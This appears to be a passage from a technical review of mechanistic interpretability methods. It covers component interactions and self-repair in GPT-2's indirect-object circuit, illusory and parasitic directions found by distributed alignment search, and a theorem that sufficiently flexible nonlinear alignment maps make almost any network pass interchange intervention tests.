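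These terms can be large enough that ablating more heads does less damage. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads, including those 26, lowers it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so these heads help the model in the first case and push it toward the wrong name in the second.

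Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, also find that the effects of pairs of heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small are not additive on gender-bias prompts. Vig and colleagues had found that the heads' separate effects on such prompts summed to within 12% of their joint effect. Both findings can be true because positive and negative interactions between heads can cancel in the total, but a researcher studying one particular pair can't rely on that cancellation.

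Cross-interactions also limit what we can learn from a head's own INT. The four backups most like name movers have a negative INT, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers and should each matter more when the name movers are ablated. However, three of the four have about the same effect either way. Another backup, L10H2, has an INT of only −0.07, but its TIE grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. Under the same ablation, L11H2 goes from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

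Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue for reporting INT rather than trying to eliminate it. The only certain way to control for it is to search over all combinations of components, which is infeasible. But a large INT for one component indicates that its effect depends on the prompt and on the rest of the network. They note that epidemiologists treat interactions as findings in their own right. In one study, drinking alcohol appeared to promote a stomach infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones, a difference that an average over both groups would have hidden.

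The argument supports a warning well, but gives weaker support for reading a head's function from its INT. In the IOI circuit, heads with similar functions had similar values, but Wang and colleagues had already identified those functions by ablating whole groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the values may be hard to interpret in a model whose functions are less neatly separated.

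### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups by accident when they knocked out all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed a copy. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages redundancy. However, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate even in models trained without dropout.

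This self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models and compared each head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token with how much that logit fell. If a head contributed 0.5 and the logit fell by only 0.2, later components had repaired 0.3. On average, later components partly repaired the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. An average rate of repair is therefore a poor predictor of what an ablation will do on a particular prompt.

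Some of the repair involves no backup at all. Layer normalization divides the final stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 from a logit of 12, and S/S′, the ratio of the layer normalization scale before ablation to the scale after it, is 1.02, the logit changes by (12 × 0.02) − (0.5 × 1.02) = −0.27. Rescaling therefore offsets nearly half of the loss, although no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. Interpretability researchers often treat layer normalization as linear or ignore it.

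Gong and colleagues search systematically for backup heads by measuring how much each head's ablation effect grows after they remove a chosen primary set of heads. They prove that no score computed for single components of the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head. In the IOI circuit, their method separated the eight documented backups from the other heads with an AUC-ROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. The result depended on which heads they removed, since the AUC-ROC fell to 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage.

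They also checked that these heads carry out the repair. After the loss of the name movers, the eight backups' combined direct contribution to the right answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and holding all eight at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. These totals are compatible with the finding that three of the backups don't respond to the loss, since others, such as L10H2 and L11H2, do.

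The method is less accurate beyond the documented backups. In 12 further tests covering four mechanisms, the growth scores agreed in direction with each head's measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The scores can suggest where to look for backups, but they can't reliably predict how much each will compensate on new prompts.

### Causes that single interventions miss

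Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces these failures to the definition of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. If the rocks arrive together, the bottle would still have broken if either one were missing, which philosophers call overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, this is preemption. Backup heads are like Billy's rock in the second case, since their role appears only after someone removes the component that acted first.

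Mueller advises researchers to activate inactive components as well as ablate active ones, which amounts to measuring both the PIE and the TIE.

Also, if one event depends on a second, and the second depends on a third, the first may still not depend on the third. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can shape an intermediate representation without measurably affecting the output. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. A previous study had found a feature in it that promotes the next item in a list, but had kept only components that affected the output, which left the feature's origin unexplained. Mueller instead traced what affected the feature and found features earlier in the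 model that detect numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. This showed that the feature responds mainly to numerical lists, which matters for predicting how the model will continue other kinds of list.

Mueller cautions that, as of 2024, researchers had documented preemption in large language models but not overdetermination by fully redundant simultaneous causes. When several components push toward the same output, each usually adds something measurable. A later result from the greater-than task fits this description. In GPT-2 small, ablating one early MLP reduces performance by 0.374, ablating another reduces it by 0.517, and ablating both reduces it by 1.107. Scoring the MLPs one at a time would find both but underestimate their joint importance.

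### Searching for circuits with interactions in mind

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces JuntaLearner, a search method that scores sets of heads. The method can also hold some downstream components, called witnesses, at their original values so that they can't compensate. In the story of the bottle, this means stipulating that Billy's rock never hits, so whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw. In the IOI circuit, the ordinary TIE was 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the name movers. With witnesses, it was 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers, so the name movers ranked higher, as expected.

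Testing every combination of sets and witnesses would take too long, so JuntaLearner learns which sets to test:

1. Give every head a trainable score, and draw sets of heads in which high-scoring heads are more likely to appear.
2. Replace each set's activations with their values from the corrupted prompt, holding some, all or none of the downstream heads fixed as witnesses.
3. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads whose sets cause large losses.
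4. Shrink the sets as training proceeds, for example from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 in GPT-2 small.
5. Rank the heads by the gradients they accumulated along the way.

Large early sets can expose effects that appear only when several heads change together, and small later sets help isolate the heads responsible. The experiments covered five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each circuit has three scores. Kill is the drop in performance from ablating the circuit, as a share of the drop from ablating all heads. Faithfulness is the performance that remains after ablating everything else. Net is kill minus the average damage that ablating the circuit does to other tasks. The table averages each score over circuit sizes, giving small circuits extra weight, and then over the 15 combinations of model and task.

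| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Worst net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact TIE, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| MAttr, which trains for faithfulness | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, a gradient approximation | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

On average, accounting for interactions improved very little on the exact single-head TIE. Choosing the best setting for each task and measure raised the scores to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues used those same scores to choose the settings. JuntaLearner beat all the rival methods on Llama when they pooled the five tasks, and it took at most 16 minutes there, compared with 97 for exact scoring. Training on shrinking sets worked better than training on single heads in all three models. The witnesses were less useful, since holding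 all of them fixed lowered every score in GPT-2 and Llama and improved only net in Qwen3.

These results suggest that single-head scores are often good enough for choosing a circuit, even though INT distorts them. Predicting the size of an effect on a new input is harder because it requires accurate values as well as the correct ranking of heads.

### Carrying an effect to a new input

The curvature formula also applies to forecasts. Suppose the same change δ<sub>M</sub> occurs on two backgrounds, one that a researcher has tested and one that a new prompt creates. The two effects differ by δ<sub>M</sub>ᵀ H̄ δ<sub>B</sub>, where δ<sub>B</sub> is now the difference between the backgrounds. Measuring the effect on the first background can't determine this term. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) similarly concludes that patching one site can't, in general, determine whether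 a head's effect will stay the same when another part of the circuit changes. Within the IOI circuit, the negative name mover L10H7 has a TIE of −1.25 in the intact model, −0.62 without L8H6 and +0.27 without the name movers. A forecast based on the intact model would get the sign wrong when the name movers are removed.

Changing the prompts can expose the same problem without ablating the full model. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added sentences such as "Mary was happy" to IOI prompts, so that the right answer also occurred more than once. They then compared GPT-2 small with the 26-head circuit running alone.

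| Occurrences of the right name | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The extra sentences hardly affected the circuit alone, but they reduced the full model's margin by almost two thirds. The results differ because the ablation that isolates the circuit cuts the connections that the duplicate-token heads need to detect the repeated "Mary". They detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit always suppresses "John", the incorrect answer. In the full model, L8H6 divides its attention between the two repeated names.

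The stated algorithm predicted the model's behavior no better. It doesn't specify an answer when both names repeat, yet the model still preferred the right name about 89% of the time. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original heads again, with some added connections, even though the measured effects did not carry over to those prompts.

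Researchers can safely treat effects as additive when INT is small compared with the TIE on individual prompts, and when the test pairs differ at least as much as the tested inputs differ from the new ones. Averages can't establish this, since the PIE varied across prompts by more than its mean for 22 of the 26 IOI heads. For a set of components, researchers should also compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. The 0.996 agreement between the two measures on the subject-verb task supports ranking heads by either one when one noun changes between singular and plural, but not when the rest of the sentence changes too. In that case, researchers need to measure the effect again on a background like the new one.

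## Can a linear representation pass the test without being the one the model uses?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a direction that passes the swap test by combining two unrelated parts of an activation. One part differs between the base and the source, and the other affects the later layers. The swap then turns a difference in the first part into a change in the second, which never happens when the network runs normally. Researchers agree that this occurs but disagree about whether it makes the resulting explanation wrong.

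### A disconnected direction joined to a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number. It turns the input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The third neuron does the copying. The first is disconnected, since it varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input but would change the output if set to another value.

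Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along the diagonal between the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2, adds 2 to each of them, half the difference of 4 in the first neuron. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both directions have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, although the diagonal leaves out the third neuron, which does the copying.

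A reading along the diagonal also predicts the output perfectly on ordinary inputs, because the first and third neurons always have the same value on those inputs. If a new kind of input changed only the first neuron, the prediction would change but the output would not.

### The same pattern in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the name position to avoid, and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations, called its null space, cannot affect anything later.

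Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in the MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped each between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap would make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows the percentage of the logit difference each swap removed, with the share of answers it flipped in parentheses. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

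| What the swap replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| That direction without its null-space part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that cannot affect later layers, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly favors the right name. The residual direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Every dimension of the residual stream can affect later layers, so for this column the null space is the part that does not affect where the three name movers attend. The residual direction is also close to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

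Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping a single direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in layers where swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing an MLP's weights in layers that don't appear to store it.

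### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reproduced the main IOI result, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They object to calling this result an illusion, arguing that activations naturally vary in directions that the next weights ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually overlap with the null space of those weights.

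Their example is the third neuron of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine direction. It splits into a null-space part and a remainder:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).

Swapping with only the remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is 20% of the original effect, so the genuine direction counts as an illusion under this test.

The result depends on whether the remainder is rescaled, because its length is only 0.45 and the swap formula assumes a length of 1. Makelov and colleagues in effect rescale it by swapping the subspace it spans. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make the genuine direction look worse, but the arithmetic gives an output of 5, the full effect. With rescaling, the diagonal direction also passes, because the output depends on only one combination of neurons, 2h₂ + h₃, and removing the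 null-space part of any direction leaves that combination. Without rescaling, the diagonal direction keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the genuine direction keeps. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues are therefore right that overlap with the null space is not enough to discredit a direction. The evidence against the MLP direction in GPT-2 is stronger because it also includes the results from the whole-activation swap and the random weights.

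The reply also points out that the copying network has more than one correct description. If we replace the first two neurons with the diagonal and the direction perpendicular to it, the network computes x − x + x. The diagonal carries one copy of x, the second coordinate cancels a copy, and the third neuron carries another. Causal abstraction doesn't favor either description. Makelov and colleagues concede this about the toy network. But they argue that in a transformer, the equivalent change of description would mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses it, even though MLPs and attention heads seem to do different jobs. They also think it's unlikely that one MLP after another contains strong signals that almost exactly cancel. This plausibility argument doesn't rule out cancellation in any particular MLP.

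Wu and colleagues also question the evidence. They regard an IIA of 4% as a failure to find any structure, and they note that the logit difference can drop by a large percentage when almost nothing has changed. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a drop of about 50%. But GPT-2 small starts with odds of roughly 33 to 1 in favor of the right name, and a drop of 46.7% would reduce them to about 6 to 1, so the effect on IOI is substantial even though it rarely flips the answer. The objection to the factual experiment is more serious, because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so there is no evidence that it would work for any other fact.

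Much of the remaining disagreement is about the label. Neither side claims that GPT-2 small relies on the layer 8 MLP for name position, and Atticus Geiger coauthored both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). For forecasting, the label matters less than what the MLP direction is used for. The direction can predict what will happen if a developer edits the model along it, but it can monitor the unedited model only while its inert part stays correlated with the signal the name movers use.

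### Linking gender to the verb

A parasite feature arises when an alignment map joins a discriminating direction and a steering direction so that they look like one variable. The discriminating direction separates inputs by some property, and the steering direction changes the output when an intervention moves the activation along it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that neither direction has to be inert or dormant. The model may use both, but for unrelated purposes.

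In the following example, the activation at a sentence's subject has two coordinates. The first is gender, negative for masculine and positive for feminine, and the second is number, negative for singular and positive for plural. The later layers use only number to choose between "is" and "are". A researcher tests the false hypothesis that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The base input, "the man", has the activation (−2, −1), and the source input, "the woman", has (2, −1).

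1. Choose the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2.
2. Subtract the base from the source, which gives (4, 0). The part of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2).
3. Add that part to the base, which gives (0, 1).

The swap changes number from −1 to 1, so the verb changes from "is" to "are", as the false hypothesis predicts. Swapping in the other direction gives (0, −3) and the verb "is", which the hypothesis also predicts. But both subjects were singular, so the swap created a difference in number from their difference in gender.

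The diagonal controls the verb in these swaps but doesn't predict it in ordinary runs. The next table adds two plural subjects and lists "are" as the prediction whenever the sum of the two coordinates is positive.

| Subject | Activation | Sum | Forecast | Actual verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | (−2, −1) | −3 | is | is |
| The woman | (2, −1) | 1 | are | is |
| The men | (−2, 1) | −1 | is | are |
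| The women | (2, 1) | 3 | are | are |

The forecast is right half the time, no better than guessing, while grammatical number alone would predict every verb correctly. Anyone using a direction to forecast should therefore check its readings against the model's outputs without intervention. That check is easy here because the model never follows the false rule. It is less useful when the model already gives the answers the hypothesis predicts.

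### Why a more flexible map makes linking easier

DAS uses a rotation, so the swap measures the difference between the two inputs along the same direction in which it changes the base. As a result, a swap along one direction in the example can change number by at most half of the gap in gender. The gap is 4, so number can change by 2, which is enough to move it from −1 to the plural side of 0. If the two genders were at −0.5 and 0.5, the largest change would be 0.5, and the verb would stay singular.

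A general invertible linear map can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

h<sub>new</sub> = h<sub>base</sub> + [r · (h<sub>source</sub> − h<sub>base</sub>)] w, where r · w = 1.

With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2), even a gender gap of 1 changes number by 2 and flips the verb. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists for any discriminating and steering directions that aren't parallel, provided that inputs of the same class lie close enough together along the discriminating direction. The map flips the output exactly when the base and source belong to different classes. A rotation can do the same under stricter conditions, one of which is that the gap between the classes exceeds the natural variation along the steering direction.

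### Agreement, addition and sentiment

The experiments compared ordinary rotations with a slightly more flexible class of maps, which rotate the whole activation, apply an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and then swap one of those two.

To test the false rule about gender in real models, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences with singular subjects and tested them on 50 others. They scored each swap by how much it raised the log odds of the verb form the rule predicts. In Pythia-1B, the flexible maps had a strong effect across layers, larger than that of rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation, or about 17-fold and 8-fold increases in the odds. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation did at least as well, at 2.53 against 2.46, so ordinary DAS can also make the false rule appear to hold. For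 comparison, a flexible map for genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B scored 4.3.

It is implausible that gender determines a verb's number, but a model could plausibly use the carried 1 when it adds. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the carry with DAS worked only about half the time, while swapping it with the flexible map worked much more often.

Sutter and colleagues ran three checks on this apparent success:

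- They moved test prompts to points all over the two-dimensional space that the map had learned and recorded how the answers changed. The sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up.
- They removed the two-dimensional space altogether. Accuracy on addition went from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random spaces of the same size.
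- They trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every one of these maps reached at least 96.6% accuracy.

The last check is especially informative because no sensible way of adding numbers has a carry that changes the total by 3. A method that finds this "variable" as easily as the real one gives little reason to believe in either. The high score of the map for 10 is therefore weak evidence, although this doesn't prove that the map is parasitic. The ablation is less conclusive because, as Sutter and colleagues note, other components could compensate for the loss. Llama could also still have a carry variable in some nonlinear form.

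Testing on new words does not solve the problem. In another experiment, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make entertainment produce "positive" and food produce "negative", whatever the adjectives. On nouns and adjectives not used to train the map, swapping the topic made the intended label 37 times as probable relative to the other label. The link generalized because the model also separates food from entertainment for new words.

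They recommend more expressive maps when rotations fail, but only with rigorous checks for parasitic links. Their definition requires the two directions to be "causally independent". They describe this condition informally and find it hard to make exact for a deep network. Right angles between the directions suggest a problem but do not prove there is one.

For addition, comparing the direction with ordinary outputs would not have exposed the problem. Llama nearly always adds correctly, so whether a sum carries a 1 is closely related to the answer it gives. The failure would matter for predicting mistakes, because if the model's answer doesn't depend on this direction, whether the carry reading is correct doesn't indicate whether the sum will be.

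### When a swap leaves the natural range

The swapped activation in the gender example, (0, 1), has a gender of 0, which none of the four subjects has. If later layers use gender to choose between "he" and "she", the swap also disturbs that choice, and a test that checks only the verb won't detect this.

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study such departures in general. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates avoids this problem. They also found that three common interventions in language models moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution: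 adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and making the Boundless DAS swaps from the Alpaca price task.

A departure can be harmless. If it lies in the next layer's null space, it does not change that layer's output. If later layers respond only to whether each coordinate is positive or negative, an unusual combination of sizes has no effect either. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim under test, since it may leave the final output unchanged but alter an intermediate layer that the researcher wants to explain.

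Grant and colleagues built a small network to show a harmful case. It assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. On natural class A inputs, either the first or the second unit is active, and the third is inactive on every natural input. When they add the average difference between the classes to one class B input, the sum rises from 0 to 0.5 and the network classifies the input as A, but only the third unit is active. The intervention therefore produces the answer A through a unit that the network never uses to recognize natural class A inputs.

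The same intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context value c can change the answer to a third class, C. Given the weights, natural inputs from classes A and B produce C only when c is above 1.25. After the intervention, they produce C whenever c is above 0.75. A researcher who tested the intervention only with c below 0.75 would see it succeed every time, then wrongly predict A for values of c between 0.75 and 1.25.

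Behavior that depends on the silent unit is irrelevant to predicting the unmodified model and can mislead. But developers who plan to steer the model with the same intervention do need to predict that behavior, and they should test the intervention in the contexts where they will use it.

### Keeping swaps close to natural activations

To reduce these departures, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training. For each swap, they average natural activations whose variables have the values the swap is supposed to produce. The penalty grows with the distance and the angle between the swapped activation and this average. On the Alpaca price task, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA.

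They developed a second version that applies only to the dimensions the alignment identifies as causal, and tested it on small classifiers with artificial data. Training on the penalty alone reduced the distance between the natural and swapped distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA of 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. This training also improved accuracy when they transferred an alignment to a different set of classes. Over 30 trained alignments, the distance on the training classes explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new ones. Distance is therefore a promising warning sign for distribution shift, although the 30 alignments came from two artificial datasets and differed only in random seed and training objective.

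Grant and colleagues don't present the penalty as a full solution. It reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway. Sutter and colleagues point out that a parasitic swap may land near activations that the model produces naturally on other inputs. Measuring the swap's distance from the natural range as a whole would then not reveal it.

Comparing the swapped activation with the right natural activations could work better. In the gender example, the average activation for singular feminine subjects is (2, −1), for which the model outputs "is". The penalty would pull the swapped activation toward that point, but the false hypothesis requires the output "are", so the two training objectives would conflict. A sharp fall in IIA as the penalty increases could therefore help expose a parasitic link, but this has not yet been tested on real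 parasite features.

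## Can a flexible enough alignment make any network pass?

The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function as an alignment map. Most researchers use rotations, but a network might store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. More expressive maps could find such variables, but they also make spurious pathways easier to find, as *Parasite Features* showed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any network that solves a task will pass the interchange intervention test for every algorithm that solves it.

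### Variables that a linear map cannot isolate

The clearest case for nonlinear maps comes from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary in a single vector, the state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat up to nine random tokens. A network with only 48 numbers in its state repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, so the state must contain both the tokens and their order.

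The storage method resembles writing the digits 3, 5 and 2 as the number 352. Each digit has its own scale, but all three lie on one number line, so a linear swap can only replace the whole number. Changing just the 5 to a 7 requires knowing its position and adding 2 × 10. The small networks likewise give a token's vector the same direction at every position and use the vector's size to mark the position. When repeating the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest vector, removes it from the state and moves on to the next. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

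The table shows how often the network repeated the intended sequence after each of three interventions, which were all meant to change chosen tokens and leave the rest alone.

| Numbers in the state | One linear subspace per token | One linear subspace per adjacent pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
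| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

A researcher who tried only linear maps on the smallest networks would conclude that they don't store the tokens separately. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did find linear subspaces in equally small networks that didn't receive their own previous output as input, so the search method doesn't explain the negative result.

The largest networks, in the bottom rows, have a separate linear subspace for each position, yet the onion intervention, which uses a nonlinear map, works on them too. Csordás and colleagues suspect that it can imitate the way these networks store tokens, so its success doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation.

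Large language models also have curved representations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week around a loop when it answers questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Moving an activation along the loop shifts the answer through the days in order. Moving it in a straight line cuts across the middle, where the probability jumps between nonadjacent days or sometimes goes to unrelated words. For questions about ages, distance along the curve correlated at 0.999 with the difference between the model's output distributions, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distance. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem when a model estimates a normal distribution, where steering the mean in a straight line from 300 toward 700 also made the predicted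 distribution much too wide along the way.

A linear alignment map may still work for these curves, because a loop can lie inside a linear subspace, and swapping the whole subspace would move the activation from one day's point to another's. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly. The carried 1 in Llama's addition is a possible exception, but the evidence is weak.

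### Why a perfect map exists

The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* rests on five assumptions:

1. One could number all the possible inputs, as is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every answer, some activation in that layer makes the rest of the network give that answer.
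4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They also found that no two of 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network produced matching activations. The third assumption can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, though it seems to hold in practice. The fifth is hard to satisfy because real models make mistakes.

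The proof relies on an activation identifying its input, and therefore the value of every high-level variable. It rewrites the activation in new coordinates that each identify the input on their own. A single real number is enough to do this because there are more real numbers than inputs. In the earlier swap in the equality task, for example, the base is (1, 1, 2, 3), the source is (4, 5, 6, 6), and one coordinate could stand for Left.

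1. In the base run, every coordinate contains a code for (1, 1, 2, 3).
2. The swap replaces the Left coordinate with a code for (4, 5, 6, 6).
3. No input produces this mixture of codes, so the proof is free to choose which activation it corresponds to, as long as nothing else uses that activation.
4. The codes identify both inputs, so they determine the answer that the algorithm gives after the swap, which is True. The proof therefore chooses an activation for which the network outputs True.

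There are always enough activations to choose from, because if one activation makes the network answer True, so do the infinitely many activations close enough to it.

The network passes even if it never computes Left, because whoever builds the map works out the algorithm's answer in advance and picks an activation that produces it. The same construction works for any other algorithm that solves the task, including one that stores only the first object. Sutter and colleagues compare the construction to extreme overfitting because it requires perfect information about the activations and the rest of the network.

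### What happens when researchers train such maps

The proof doesn't show that gradient descent can find a map of this kind. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. Each layer splits the activation in two and adds a nonlinear function of one half to the other, a step that subtraction can undo. More layers make the map more flexible.

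The first experiments used networks with 16 neurons per layer that had learned the equality task. When the alignment map was a rotation, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the two equalities fell sharply by the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With the flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer helped to locate the variables. The most flexible map also exceeded 80% IIA on networks with random weights. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached high IIA too.

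A second task shows that a flexible map can also hide which algorithm a network uses. Suppose A, B and C are three equalities between objects. "(A and B) or (B and C)" always gives the same answer as "B and (A or C)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the steps of the first formula and another to store those of the second. With a rotation, the formula each network was trained on had an IIA of about 100% in the relevant layer, while the other formula had about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With the flexible map, the other formula did almost as well as the one the network was trained on.

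The flexible map failed in one case, the algorithm that stores only the first object, where IIA stayed around 50%, which is chance. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it could not exceed 55% even on its training data. They concluded that a perfect map was probably too complicated for the reversible network to represent.

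They also tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification (IOI). The high-level model had a single variable, which recorded whether the first or the second name to appear was the subject of the final clause. With the flexible map, IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters still couldn't do the task. The map could align them with the high-level model anyway, but less accurately than before training.

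The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer reversible network as the alignment map, IIA was nearly perfect throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later, and rotations came close only once the model had finished training. The results varied somewhat when Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of this model with different random seeds. For one version, they couldn't find a good map, which they attribute to poor training of the map.

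The untrained models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They can still pass because a swap between two different sentences creates a new mixture of coordinates, which a flexible map can turn into whatever activation gives the desired answer. If the base and source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing and the model gives its own answer, even if that answer is wrong. Reporting the model's ordinary accuracy alongside the IIA would therefore expose these cases, but it would not expose a wrong algorithm in a model that solves the task.

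### Testing the map on new names

In the main IOI experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter model with separate sets of names for training and testing. Even the flexible map then failed on the untrained model. It still had perfect IIA on the trained model, where the rotation did reasonably well.

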